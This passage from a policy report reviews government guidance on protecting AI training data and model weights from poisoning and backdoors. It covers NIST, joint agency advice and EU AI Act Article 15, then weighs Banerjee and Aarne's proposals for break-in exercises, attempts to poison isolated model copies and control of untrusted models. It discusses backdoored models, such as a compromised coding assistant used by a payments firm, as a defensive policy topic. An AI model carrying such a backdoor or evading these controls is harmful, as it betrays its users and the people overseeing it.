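NIST is still writing the guidance that bears most directly on these problems, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which will adapt the agency's general security controls to AI, including training data and model weights. NIST gave the project that name in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". At that point the project page listed a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, and the volume for AI developers was still only planned. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) gives 2027 as the expected completion date for the series, if resources allow. A separate NIST publication, SP 800-218A, identifies which model files and data are critical to security and how developers should protect them.

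In May 2025, the NSA, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and other bodies issued joint advice on data, according to HSToday's *NSA's AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices*. The document contains ten recommendations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), and treats the data supply chain as one of three main risks. The later Australian guidance, which the NSA and the British agency also joined, gives more specific instructions for models, such as keeping a registry of tested and approved versions.

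Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires high-risk systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning attacks on training data or pretrained components. This duty has not taken effect. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes a July 2026 regulation that extended the deadlines. They are now December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

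| Source | Main request | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, SP 800-218A | Identify and protect security-critical model files and data | No |
| NIST, control overlays | Apply specific security controls to data, weights and settings | Unfinished |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre, with US and British agencies | Quarantine outside data, use trusted sources, verify files and keep bills of materials | No |
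| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | List an AI system's models, datasets and other components | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Prevent, detect and respond to data and model poisoning in high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

None of these requires a developer to prove that a model has no backdoor, which is sensible because nobody knows how to prove that for a large language model. The agencies mostly ask for steps that an inspector can verify, such as keeping records. Article 15 comes closer to requiring a result, but the phrase "where appropriate" leaves how much a company has to do open to dispute. The article probably wouldn't cover the coding assistant, since writing software for a payments firm doesn't by itself make an AI system high-risk.

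### The case for government action

Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies won't solve these problems alone, and recommend four things to the US government:

- Intelligence agencies should try to break into AI companies' training systems, while private security firms try to poison models on isolated copies of those systems.
- NIST should write voluntary security standards that cover tampering as well as theft.
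- The Department of Homeland Security should set up a center where developers and security agencies share information about attacks.
- Government research agencies should fund work on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models that nobody fully trusts.

The argument is strongest where a government has something that companies can't get by hiring good security engineers, such as knowledge of what a foreign intelligence service is planning. Antitrust law may also make developers hesitate to tell competitors about a poisoning attempt, and Banerjee and Aarne want explicit legal protection for sharing that information. The proposed break-in exercises have a precedent in Eligible Receiver, a 1997 test in which an NSA team using only publicly available tools exposed serious weaknesses in US military networks and critical infrastructure.

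Banerjee and Aarne's evidence that attacks are already happening is weaker, because their example, the DeepSeek R1 episode, looks more like a jailbreak. They also aren't sure how to test defenses against poisoned pretraining data, because the effects might disappear in later training or force the developer to restart an expensive run.

Not all of these measures are meant to stay voluntary. The break-in exercises would begin with one or two willing companies, but by the third year they could become mandatory for frontier developers with large federal contracts or a critical-infrastructure designation. The proposed standards would have three levels. The lowest is meant to stop a team of about 10 people with up to $1 million, and the highest is meant to stop a state operation with 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion.

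Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their security measures impose "productivity taxes". They limit their proposals to frontier systems, partly to spare smaller developers the cost of compliance. This is reasonable for the most expensive controls. A university group that releases an open model can't defend itself against a foreign intelligence service, and requiring it to do so would probably stop the release.

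The exemption may not fully protect open-model developers. If government buyers use the standards as a benchmark, other customers may do the same, and a small team without a security department could lose work to a large company. Some of the controls also suit closed development better. Keeping filter designs secret makes it harder for attackers to prepare, but open developers often publish their data and methods so that others can inspect them. Secrecy would weaken this inspection, which is also a defense.

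The exemption also covers models that many companies use. The vendor could build its coding assistant on an open model well behind the frontier, and a backdoor in that model would harm the payments firm as much as one in a frontier model. Signing releases, publishing hashes and recording where data came from are cheap enough to expect from nearly any developer. Repeated training runs, separate filtering teams and defenses against foreign intelligence services cost far more. Governments that want these measures for widely used open models should expect to pay for at least part of them.
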